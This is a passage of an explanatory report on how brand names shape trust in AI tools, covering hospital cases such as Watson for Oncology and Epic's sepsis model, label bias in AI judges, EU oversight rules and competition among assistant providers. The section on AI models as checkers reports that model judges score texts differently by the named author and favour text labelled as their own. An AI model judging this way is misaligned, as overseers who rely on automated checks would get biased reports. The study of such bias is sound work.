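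If the effects Bracic and colleagues measured add up, they give a rough estimate of how much more a certificate counts when accuracy isn't stated. Suppose a patient who knows nothing about the AI's performance assumes it is as good as a specialist if Mayo has certified it, and only as good as a general practitioner if not. The certificate then adds about 17 points, 11.1 for the certificate itself and 5.7 for the better performance she infers from it. If she assumes an uncertified AI is worse than a general practitioner, the certificate adds about 36 points (11.1 plus 24.8), which is more than the largest effect in the experiment.

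Even the 11.1 points may include some of this. People who doubt that the AI outperforms specialists could treat Mayo's certificate as a reason to believe it. If so, the certificate should help more beside a claim of excellent performance than beside one of poor performance. Bracic and colleagues report only the average effect across all levels of performance, so their results don't show whether it does.

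Real decisions may also differ from hypothetical ones. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that choice experiments correctly predict more than 93% of real choices, which suggests that people's answers are mostly sincere. But such predictions require people to know the options' features in real life too. People usually know the price and waiting time, but not how accurate an AI assistant is on their own questions, so someone who sincerely says that accuracy matters most may still choose by name.

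## What follows for people who must check AI advice?

People who check AI advice before anyone acts on it can rarely check all of it. They must decide which answers to look at, and a trusted brand is an easy reason to skip one.

Suppose an office uses two AI tools that each make 5 errors in every 100 answers, and a check catches every error in the answers it covers. The staff trust the famous tool and check 10% of its answers. They check 50% of the unknown tool's. The number of errors that reach a decision is

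errors that pass = errors made × (1 − share checked)

The office acts on 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 errors per 100 answers from the famous tool and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 from the unknown one, even though the tools are equally good. At these checking rates, the famous tool would have to make fewer than 2.8 errors per 100 answers for the office to act on fewer of its errors than of the unknown tool's.

The harm from this habit is also hard to notice. The staff catch an average of 0.5 errors per 100 answers from the famous tool and 2.5 from the unknown one, so anyone who counts caught errors without dividing by the number of checks will think the unknown tool is five times worse. In about six out of ten batches of 100 answers, the staff will find no errors in their ten checks of the famous tool, which seems to confirm its reputation.

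The 10% and 50% are assumptions. Experimenters have mostly measured how closely people follow advice given under different names, and much less often how carefully they check it. Two medical AI systems show what can happen when a product spreads before anyone outside the company has tested it.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM later sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The health news site STAT investigated it in September 2017, and the investigation also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. About three years after the system went on sale, IBM had agreements with more than 50 hospitals, but no independent study had tested the system's advice. The research consisted of conference abstracts, and all but one came from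 paying customers or had IBM staff among the authors.

A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, had taught the system which treatments they preferred. Its recommendations did not come from data on which patients had lived longest. Some users misunderstood this. A doctor in Florida said he told patients the system was like "a worldwide consultation".

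Watson for Oncology therefore carried two famous names, IBM's and the hospital's. The hospital's name was a good reason to take the advice seriously for patients like its own, but a weaker one elsewhere. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Oncologists at a Copenhagen hospital dropped the project after finding that Watson's recommendations matched their own in about 33% of cases.

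A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson almost 100% of the time. They may have been right, since they had little or no cancer training and the best weight on advice is close to 1 when the adviser is far more accurate than the person taking it. But their lack of training also left them least able to recognize a bad recommendation, and nobody had run an independent test that could have shown whether Watson's advice was reliable.

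In July 2018, Advisory Board (2018) reported that internal IBM documents obtained by STAT described some of Watson's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". Fortune (2018) reported that, according to the documents, the cause was training on hypothetical patients instead of real ones, and that no patients had been harmed. IBM said this picture was not accurate or timely, and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Those figures show how widely the products were used, but not whether their advice was good.

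Researchers have since published many comparisons of Watson's treatment ratings with the choices of hospital cancer teams. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies. Watson rated the team's choice "recommended" or "for consideration" in 81.5% of cases, but "recommended" in only 52.7%. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson and found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.8%. Agreement tended to be lower for advanced cancers, for older patients and where hospitals had limited access to the recommended treatments.

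Agreement is an imperfect measure because it does not show who was right when Watson and the doctors differed. A hospital can still use it to see how often the system would disagree with its current practice, but the range is so wide that one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's.

IBM has since left the business. In January 2022 it agreed to sell its health division's data and analytics assets, reportedly for more than $1 billion, while keeping the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

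Hospitals probably had other reasons to sign up besides the name. Doctors told STAT that Watson saved them time searching the literature and gave patients something to read. The head of one South Korean program argued that AI would reach every field of medicine anyway, so hospitals might as well start early. And most hospitals never bought it, despite years of advertising with celebrities such as Serena Williams and Bob Dylan.

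### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells the patient-record software that many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

A University of Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. The team measured the chance that the model would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the team found 63%, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

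The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Patients with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with about 7% for all patients in the study. A warning matters most for patients whom doctors have failed to treat in time, but the ones the model flagged made up only 7% of the sepsis patients.

Much of the gap between the two accuracy figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on such a test by responding to what clinicians already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that means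 little to hospitals or patients.

Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic objected to the team's low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms, and cited a study linking its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The low threshold does not explain the 63%, which does not depend on any threshold, and a higher one would have made the model miss even more cases. The study is a fair point, because a mediocre predictor can still help if it prompts staff to look at the right patients.

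*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the original model's accuracy in later outside studies ranged from 47%, no better than a coin toss, to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

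In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| Measure | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient above another patient | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
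| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the threshold catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model was better at every site, and this time the developer's figures, 83% to 86%, were accurate. A hospital that had dismissed Epic's predictions after 2021 would have missed the improvement.

Even with a good average, the model still needed testing at each site. The score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60%. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and a hospital would have to catch those some other way. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't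 show how it performs without that adjustment.

### Trust or convenience?

A hospital that keeps its records in Epic's software can switch on Epic's model without buying from a new supplier or connecting another system. This may explain the model's spread better than admiration for the company does.

Surveys show that American hospitals tend to get AI from the vendor that already supplies their records software. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90% of hospitals that used the leading records vendor had AI that makes predictions about patients, compared with 50% of those that used other vendors. Of all hospitals with such AI, 80% got at least some of it from their records vendor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong,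 2026) names Epic as the market leader and reports that its customers were about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt AI in 2025 than other hospitals of similar size, finances and location.

Hospitals' choices for different tasks point to convenience, though trust in Epic's name could produce the same figures. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients within the records system, 77% relied only on their records vendor. Of hospitals with a chatbot for patients, which needs much less from the records, 83% relied only on other suppliers. If trust in the vendor's name were the main reason, hospitals should have favored their records vendor for chatbots too. But the vendors may have had no good chatbot to sell, which the survey cannot rule out.

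The brand name also doesn't easily explain why hospitals have been slow to upgrade, because both versions of the sepsis model carry it. In August 2025, nearly three years after the revised model came out, 95 organizations used it and more than 100 still used the original. Adopting the revised model takes work. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, staff had to match the model's inputs to their own records and train it on about 250,000 past visits.

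Chang and colleagues found that customers of the leading vendor were more likely than others to test their AI locally for accuracy and bias, which is evidence against the idea that a dominant name makes customers careless. Large hospitals and members of hospital groups also tested more, so the leading vendor's customers may test more because they have more staff and money. In 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. The surveys cover only whether hospitals said they ran tests, not how good the tests were.

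The remedy depends on whether a hospital uses an AI system out of trust or convenience. A hospital that trusts a brand name too much needs evidence about accuracy, while one that uses whatever comes with its software may already know the evidence and needs a reason to spend money on switching.

### AI models as checkers

Companies increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models because people cannot read it all. These checkers don't get tired, but a brand name can still affect their judgments.

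*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge a text differently depending on which model is named as its author. Each model wrote ten short blog posts, and each judged all thirty with no names, the true names or one of two sets of false names. The judges picked the best post on each topic and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. Changing the names moved the preference votes by up to 50 percentage points and the scores by up to 12. Posts labelled "Claude" generally did better and posts labelled "Gemini" did worse, whichever model had written them.

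The model judges may have favored themselves, or they may have learned the models' reputations from their training data. Claude's votes for its own posts weakly support the second explanation. It chose them 47% of the time without names and 60% under its own name. It chose them 54% of the time under ChatGPT's name but only 18% under Gemini's. If Claude simply favored itself, both false names should have counted against its posts. The comparison is rough because the names on the other posts also changed and the test covered only ten topics.

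Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that an experiment with real model names cannot separate self-preference from reputation. They removed both the names and the writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200, thirty times, and then judged one another's selections on a seven-point scale.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges whose ratings varied too little to be useful (at least 81% fell on two neighboring scores). In a second experiment, the judges saw selections labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model", whether or not that was true. The same selection scored about 0.43 points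 higher when labeled as the judge's own, and all ten judges leaned this way. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, the label moved overall ratings by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility ratings.

Together, the two studies show that AI judges react to labels, even when the label is only "yours." Neither isolates the effect of reputation. A cleaner test would have a judge rate text it did not write, under the names of two rival companies, with the other options held fixed.

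An AI checker from a different company won't catch every error, because models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. In the office example, if an automated checker reads every answer from both tools but misses 40% of the errors, changing the labels won't help catch the ones it missed.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the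 necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Automation bias can be large. In *Whom Do We Trust* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023), 48 people answered 20 questions about wilderness survival in a messaging app, with help from either a chatbot or a human. An experimenter secretly played both assistants, using nearly the same script. The assistant disputed the person's answer on half of the questions, whether the answer was right or wrong. People changed their answer 64% of the time when they thought a chatbot had disputed it and 31% when they thought a person had. Those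 with the human assistant sent 75 messages defending their choices, and those with the chatbot sent 4. The study did not compare brands, and the chatbot replied faster, which may have made it seem more certain.

Being aware of this probably does little to prevent it. In the experiment with a flattering AI, warning labels changed how people saw it but not how much it influenced them. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of outputs to check or require a test of whether overseers catch errors. A provider could meet the requirement with a paragraph in a manual, while staff go on approving whatever a trusted product recommends. The Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, but as with the sepsis model, a declared figure can rest on a definition the user would not choose.

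### Deciding what to check

Hiding the tool's name from the checker takes little effort, and the experiments with AI judges support it. For human checkers the support is indirect, since people also change their answers when only the label on advice changes. Style can still reveal which tool gave the advice. Chae and colleagues could identify which of ten models had made a selection 51% of the time from the chosen items alone, when guessing would give 10%. Hiding the name also removes useful information if one tool is worse. An office can get most of both benefits if one person uses past results to decide how many answers to check from each tool, and another judges those answers without knowing their source.

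The best starting point for gathering those past results is a test on the organization's own cases, which the Copenhagen oncologists ran before buying Watson. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough test at Mass General Brigham. For almost six months, the revised sepsis model scored every adult patient without showing the scores to any clinician. It ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 85%, 89% or 94% of the time, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Because clinicians couldn't see the scores, the model couldn't influence the decisions that helped determine which patients counted as having sepsis.

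The shopkeeper can copy the method by collecting both assistants' forecasts for a few months while she orders on her own judgment. The method works only for questions whose right answer eventually becomes known. She can use a public label or a published score to choose which tools to try first, but not to tell how well they forecast her shop's sales.

A useful test may need more cases than people expect. If a tool makes no errors in 60 randomly chosen answers, its true error rate is probably below about 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a tool that errs 5% of the time and one that errs 10% of the time, a checker needs about 430 answers from each. A large hospital can check that many answers more easily than a small one, which may also have fewer specialists to notice mistakes.

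Once a tool is in use, the checker should record each check, its result, the tool and the version. The number of checks matters as much as the number of errors, as the office example shows. The version matters because an old record can make a better new model look worse than it is, or a worse one look better. If an old version made 20 errors in 200 checked answers and its replacement made 1 in 50, the pooled error rate is 8.4%, but the current rate is closer to 2%. Chatbot users, who can't see the version, can record the date instead and watch for a change.

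The office can use those records to decide how to divide its checks. The table shows how many errors go unchecked when each tool produces 100 answers and the staff have time to check 60 in total.

| Errors made: famous tool, unknown tool | 10 checks on the famous tool, 50 on the unknown one | 30 checks on each | All 60 on the tool with more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2, 8 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
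| 8, 2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

When the tools are equally good, how staff divide a fixed number of checks makes no difference. Trusting the famous name then does harm only if it leads them to do fewer checks in total. The second row supports a common objection to treating every tool alike. If the famous tool deserves its reputation, checking both equally lets 7.0 errors through, compared with 5.8 when staff rely on the name. In the third row, the reputation is wrong, and relying on the name is the worst choice.

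Allocating checks by measured error rates works better than both rules, but putting all the checks on the worse tool would leave the better one unchecked when its model changes. Keeping ten checks per batch on the better tool raises the errors that pass from 5.2 to 5.8. If an update raised its error rate from 2% to 8%, those checks would find an average of 2.4 errors over three batches instead of 0.6. The staff should choose these checks at random, because checking only answers that seem odd would miss the plausible mistakes.

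Error rates alone are still not enough to decide which answers to check when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the reputable tool writes medication instructions and makes 2 errors per 100 answers, while the other writes appointment reminders and makes 8. If a wrong instruction does ten times as much harm as a wrong reminder, checking an answer from the reputable tool prevents two and a half times as much harm on average, even if its reputation is deserved.

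## What follows for competition between AI providers?

When users cannot tell how good an AI assistant is, a trusted brand may protect its provider from a rival that gives better answers. Economists have explained how this can happen.

### What it costs to build a name

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) considers a market like Klein and Leffler's, where buyers can judge quality only after buying. Buyers expect a firm to sell the same quality as last time, and they expect the lowest quality from a firm with no track record. A newcomer with a good product must therefore sell it at the price of a bad one until buyers learn how good it is. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), derives the resulting price.

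Suppose a good assistant costs its maker $15 per user in each period, the worst assistant on the market costs $5, and the interest rate is 5% per period. A newcomer with a good assistant can charge only $5 at first, so it loses $10 on each user. To earn that back it needs a margin of 5% of $10, or $0.50, in every later period. The price of a good assistant settles at $15.50:

price = cost of good quality + interest rate × (cost of good quality − cost of worst quality)

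If the price were higher, more newcomers would accept the early loss to earn the later margin, and their entry would push the price back down.

The same $0.50 margin deters established firms from cheating their users, as in Klein and Leffler's theory. A firm that quietly switched its users to the $5 assistant would gain $10.50 once, which is exactly the value of continuing to earn the honest margin, discounted at 5%. This deterrent is a benefit to weigh against any complaint about the power of brand names.

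When users are slow to notice quality, as they normally are with AI assistants, both the margin and the newcomer's early loss grow. If users find out in only one period out of ten, the margin has to be ten times as large, which raises the price to $20. A newcomer then loses $10 per user in each period, for ten periods on average, before anyone will pay that price.

Shapiro did not think this made reputation a barrier to entry. In his model, the later margins exactly offset the early losses, so an established firm earns no more over its lifetime than a newcomer can expect to earn. He acknowledged that in other models the first firm might have a lasting advantage.

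In his model, a newcomer attracts its first customers with a low price, but the leading AI assistants already have free versions that a newcomer can't undercut. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) cites a press report that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users subscribe. A newcomer can still give away something that others charge for, but that increases its early losses.

In Shapiro's model, regulators have two ways to make entry cheaper without removing the incentive to keep quality up. They can help buyers notice quality sooner, which shrinks the necessary margin towards zero, or they can ban the worst products. If the worst assistant on the market cost $10 to run instead of $5, both the newcomer's early loss and the later margin would halve, but people who were happy with the cheaper version would lose it.

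### How a better newcomer can fail

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) summarizes a different argument, which Schmalensee made in 1982. Once the first brand of a new kind of product has worked for people, they favor it over later brands because they can't be sure that a later brand will work, even if it is of equal quality.

The gamble can also keep people away from a better brand. Suppose the shopkeeper asks her assistant 100 questions a month and it gets 80 right. She believes that a quarter of new assistants get 90 right and the rest get 70, so she expects 75 from one she has never used. The newcomer she is considering would get 90 right, but she has no way to know that.

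A user who tries a new assistant for a month will get five fewer right answers on average than if she had stayed with her current one. If she finds out which answers were right, she will almost certainly know by the end of the month whether the new assistant is better. A quarter of the time she will switch and get ten more right answers a month. That is an average gain of 2.5 a month, which makes up for the loss from the trial in two months.

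Now suppose she can check only ten of the hundred answers. Her best rule is to switch if at least nine of the ten are right. A good newcomer passes that test 74% of the time, and a bad one passes it 15% of the time. Her average monthly gain after the trial is

0.25 × 0.74 × 10 − 0.75 × 0.15 × 10 ≈ 0.7 right answers

and the trial takes about seven months to pay off. Either company may well have replaced its model by then. She is right not to bother, and the better assistant loses a customer who made no mistake.

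Unlike buyers of soap or cars, a user can try a new AI assistant without giving up the old one, by putting the same questions to both and continuing to use the old one's answers. This takes extra time, but she doesn't lose good answers during the trial. She still has few ways to check which answers are right, so the main obstacle for a newcomer in this market is that people can't judge the assistants they try.

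Historical evidence only partly supports the idea that the first brand wins. An often-cited list shows that 19 of the 25 brands that led their product categories in 1923 still led in 1983, but it starts with successful brands and so omits pioneers that had already failed. Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 categories, including failures, and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The brands that did best over the long run were early market leaders, which entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. In mainframe computers, for instance, Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated by 1955.

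Other companies sold chatbots and writing assistants before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In this respect ChatGPT looks more like IBM, which entered the computer market after Remington Rand and overtook it, than like Remington Rand. Early leads of this kind have tended to last.

### Who uses which assistant

Zou's June 2026 survey of American AI users shows how the market had divided by then. She counted an assistant as someone's main one if it handled most of the kinds of task they used AI for.

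| Assistant | Knew it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Main assistant for coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 86% | 58% | 39% |
| Gemini | 96% | 77% | 25% | 15% |
| Claude | 79% | 34% | 7% | 33% |

ChatGPT's lead comes more from keeping users than from reaching more people. About two thirds of its users made it their main assistant, compared with a third of Gemini's and a fifth of Claude's. Most of Claude's users did the bulk of their work with other assistants, even though three quarters ranked it among the three they trusted most.

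In spring 2026, Google and Anthropic held the top two places on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, ahead of OpenAI, which had 58% of main users at the time. The comparison is rough because the test ranks each company's best models, while many people use free versions that run on smaller ones, and few people spend their day asking an assistant hard factual questions. OpenAI also took first place later that year.

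Coding is an exception, but it fits the theory. Programmers see many times a day whether their code runs, and in coding the least famous of the three assistants nearly caught the leader. In other markets, too, people who know a product well rely less on brand names. Bronnenberg, Dube and colleagues (2014) found in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* that pharmacists spent almost 90% of their headache-remedy money on store brands, which are physically the same as the famous ones, compared with 71% for the average consumer.

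The coding figures have at least two other explanations. Claude may be better at coding than at other things, in which case people chose it for that strength and not because coding results are easy to check. Programmers also differ from other users. Zou found that 60% of people who work in the information industry use AI for coding, against 29% elsewhere, and that Claude's main users are 33 on average, against 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. ChatGPT still led even in coding, where its mistakes are easiest to see.

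### Other reasons to stay

Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, so trying a rival is evidently easy, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different tasks.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) interpret a similar figure more optimistically in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums, and 82% of those who gave complete answers had used two or more assistants in the previous six months. They conclude that people treat assistants as interchangeable and that switching takes almost no effort. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who occasionally opens a second assistant hasn't had to move her work, saved files or habits.

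Awan and colleagues also found something close to Schmalensee's effect. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than ChatGPT users who had come from another assistant. But people don't pick their first assistant at random, so those who started elsewhere may have wanted something different from the beginning.

In the same survey, users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were about equally satisfied, but DeepSeek was the main assistant of only 0.6% of Zou's sample, and fewer than half had heard of it. The people who rated DeepSeek had chosen to use it, and some Americans avoid it because it is Chinese, so these results are limited evidence that an unknown name is holding back a good product.

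Companies can also win users by building an assistant into products people already use. Google has built Gemini into its search engine and Gmail, and many people encounter Microsoft's Copilot at work. Only 28% of Copilot's paid plans are ones people buy for themselves. This kind of distribution seems better at getting people to try an assistant than at making them prefer it. About 35% of Zou's sample had used Copilot in the past month, but only 4% had made it their main assistant. Distribution may still help companies keep the people who do choose their assistant. People whose main assistant was Gemini were the least likely to split their tasks between companies, at 38%, while those whose main assistant was Claude were the most likely, at 51%.

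Price matters less in choosing between assistants when the basic versions are free. People who already pay for one assistant have a reason to stay with it, because a second subscription would double their bill. In Zou's choice experiment, price was the main reason for 38% of choices. About a third of ChatGPT users and a third of Claude users were on a paid plan, compared with 18% of Gemini users.

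Zou points out that saved conversations, preferences and files should also make people stay, but she did not measure how much. When she asked people why they used their main assistant, Claude's users gave the highest score to how well it matched their needs (4.0 out of 5) and the lowest to habit (3.3). People may not know their own habits, and it is easier to say that an assistant suits you than to say that you never looked at the others.

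Professional buyers show some attachment too. Caoui mentions research by Nagle and Yue, which found that software developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, kept choosing proprietary models even when openly available ones were cheaper and performed better. Brand may be one reason, but reliability, support or legal caution may also play a part.

### Blind votes

LMArena, a website that Berkeley researchers launched in 2023 and later renamed Arena, lets people compare AI models without a brand name, saved history, price or default to sway them. A visitor types a question and sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. She can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The site names the models only after she votes. It had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025.

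The site turns the votes into ratings with a method from chess. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A model with a 70-point lead should win 60% of the votes against its rival, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%. Models near the top of a leaderboard are often closer than people assume when they read that one is "number one".

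Caoui analyzed about 242,000 of these comparisons from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Voters tended to prefer answers from models that scored higher on standard tests. In his simplest estimate, a model that scored ten points higher than an otherwise identical one on a 100-point index of test scores would win about 58% of the votes. So people who don't know a model's name respond to something that tests also measure.

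Voters also respond to appearance. In the same estimates, including a table was worth about as much as nine points on the index. An answer full of "might" and "could" would win only about 45% of votes against an otherwise identical one in a neutral tone. Confident answers also lost votes, though fewer. This matters to anyone who reads the leaderboard as a track record, because voters usually can't check the facts, and a model that admits doubt may be more accurate. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts its ratings for length, formatting and loading time. Scale is hardly neutral, since Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

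OpenAI had no clear lead when people voted on AI answers with the names hidden. Caoui's estimates for the spring and summer of 2025 put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 close behind. A year later, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for 58% of Zou's sample. The votes come from enthusiasts and predate the survey, but they make it unlikely that people stay with ChatGPT mainly because they prefer its answers. People probably stay because of something that blind voting excludes, but the votes can't show what it is.

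Users may gain from competition even if they rarely switch. Caoui estimates that the value an average user gets from AI models rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and that smarter models account for about 61% of the increase. For both figures, Caoui assumes that people choose the model or company that suits them best. If a familiar name kept them from doing so, they gained less than estimated.

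### Can companies game the ranking?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined 2 million LMArena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, cast between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site had let a few large companies test several versions of a model in private and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. These companies also received far more of the site's data, which they could use to learn what its voters like.

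Private testing inflates scores partly through luck. If the 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A small company that enters one model gets no such boost, so the leaderboard is least fair to newcomers, who rely on it most.

LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the version that a company releases and that fresh votes soon remove the bias. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also promised to state openly that all providers may test several versions. According to The Decoder, LMArena disputed that entering many versions automatically gives a company an advantage.

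The reply is right that new votes correct for luck. It is weaker on the point that the programmer Simon Willison called the most interesting, that companies have an incentive to pick whichever version does best on the site and hide the rest. New votes can't correct for a company choosing a version because Arena's voters happen to like its style. Something similar had already happened. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry had been customized to optimize for human preference. Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public, which ranked far lower, and changed its rules.

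Rankings also go out of date quickly. OpenAI led on standard tests until mid-2024, but by mid-2025 Google, xAI and others had nearly caught up. A newcomer can top a ranking and be overtaken before most people have heard of the company. A famous company can keep its users after losing first place. Track records help newcomers most with people who check them often, such as developers choosing a model for their software, and with journalists who report them.

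### False accuracy claims

A newcomer can also advertise its accuracy, but that works only if people have reason to believe the figure. In the shopkeeper's case, a quarter of new assistants are good. If all of them claim to be good, she learns nothing from the claim. If the law stops two thirds of the bad ones from making it, half of the assistants still making the claim are good. She can then expect 80 right answers from one of them, as many as from the assistant she has, so on average she loses nothing by trying one. Enforcement against false claims therefore helps honest newcomers more than famous companies, whose names already persuade people.

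In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, a company that sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing on general text found 53%, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained its detector to work only on academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text. A settlement that became final in August 2025 imposed no fine, but it bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to tell its customers about the case.

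Texas had reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what any such figures mean and how it calculated them.

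Both cases involved a narrow product and a testable number. A claim that an assistant is "the most capable" is much harder for a regulator to test. Even honest figures can be hard to compare because, as Caoui notes, providers often report test scores under different conditions. A settlement without a fine also does little to deter a company that can use a false figure to sell its product for a year or two.

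### What competition authorities have looked at

Competition authorities have mostly focused on how assistants reach people. In September 2025 the judge in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. In December he set a one-year limit on contracts that make either one the default. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in October 2025 that Google's position in search was strong enough to justify special rules. The decision covered the AI summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant, and the authority said it would keep that exclusion under review.

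In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating Meta's terms that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms that month. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that it had probably broken the law and that the Commission might impose temporary measures. In January 2026, the Commission had also begun to specify how Google must give rivals access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot companies may receive data from Google's search engine.

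These measures deal with defaults and bundling, which are only some of the possible reasons people stay with one assistant. They should help get people to try rivals of Google and Meta. They do little about ChatGPT, whose lead does not depend on owning a phone system or a messaging service. A right to move conversations to another company would do more if ChatGPT's users stay because of their saved history, and better evidence about accuracy would do more if they stay because of the name. Such evidence is not among the remedies sought in any of these cases.

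Authorities should also be careful about treating a famous company's profits as proof of market power. Shapiro warned that if an accountant leaves reputation out of a firm's assets, its rate of return will look too high even under full competition. The assistant that earns $5 a period in the slow-learning example is only recovering the $100 or so per user that it lost while it was unknown. To distinguish this recovery of early losses from the effect of a real barrier, an authority would have to find out what the company spent to become known and whether a rival with equally good answers could do the same today.
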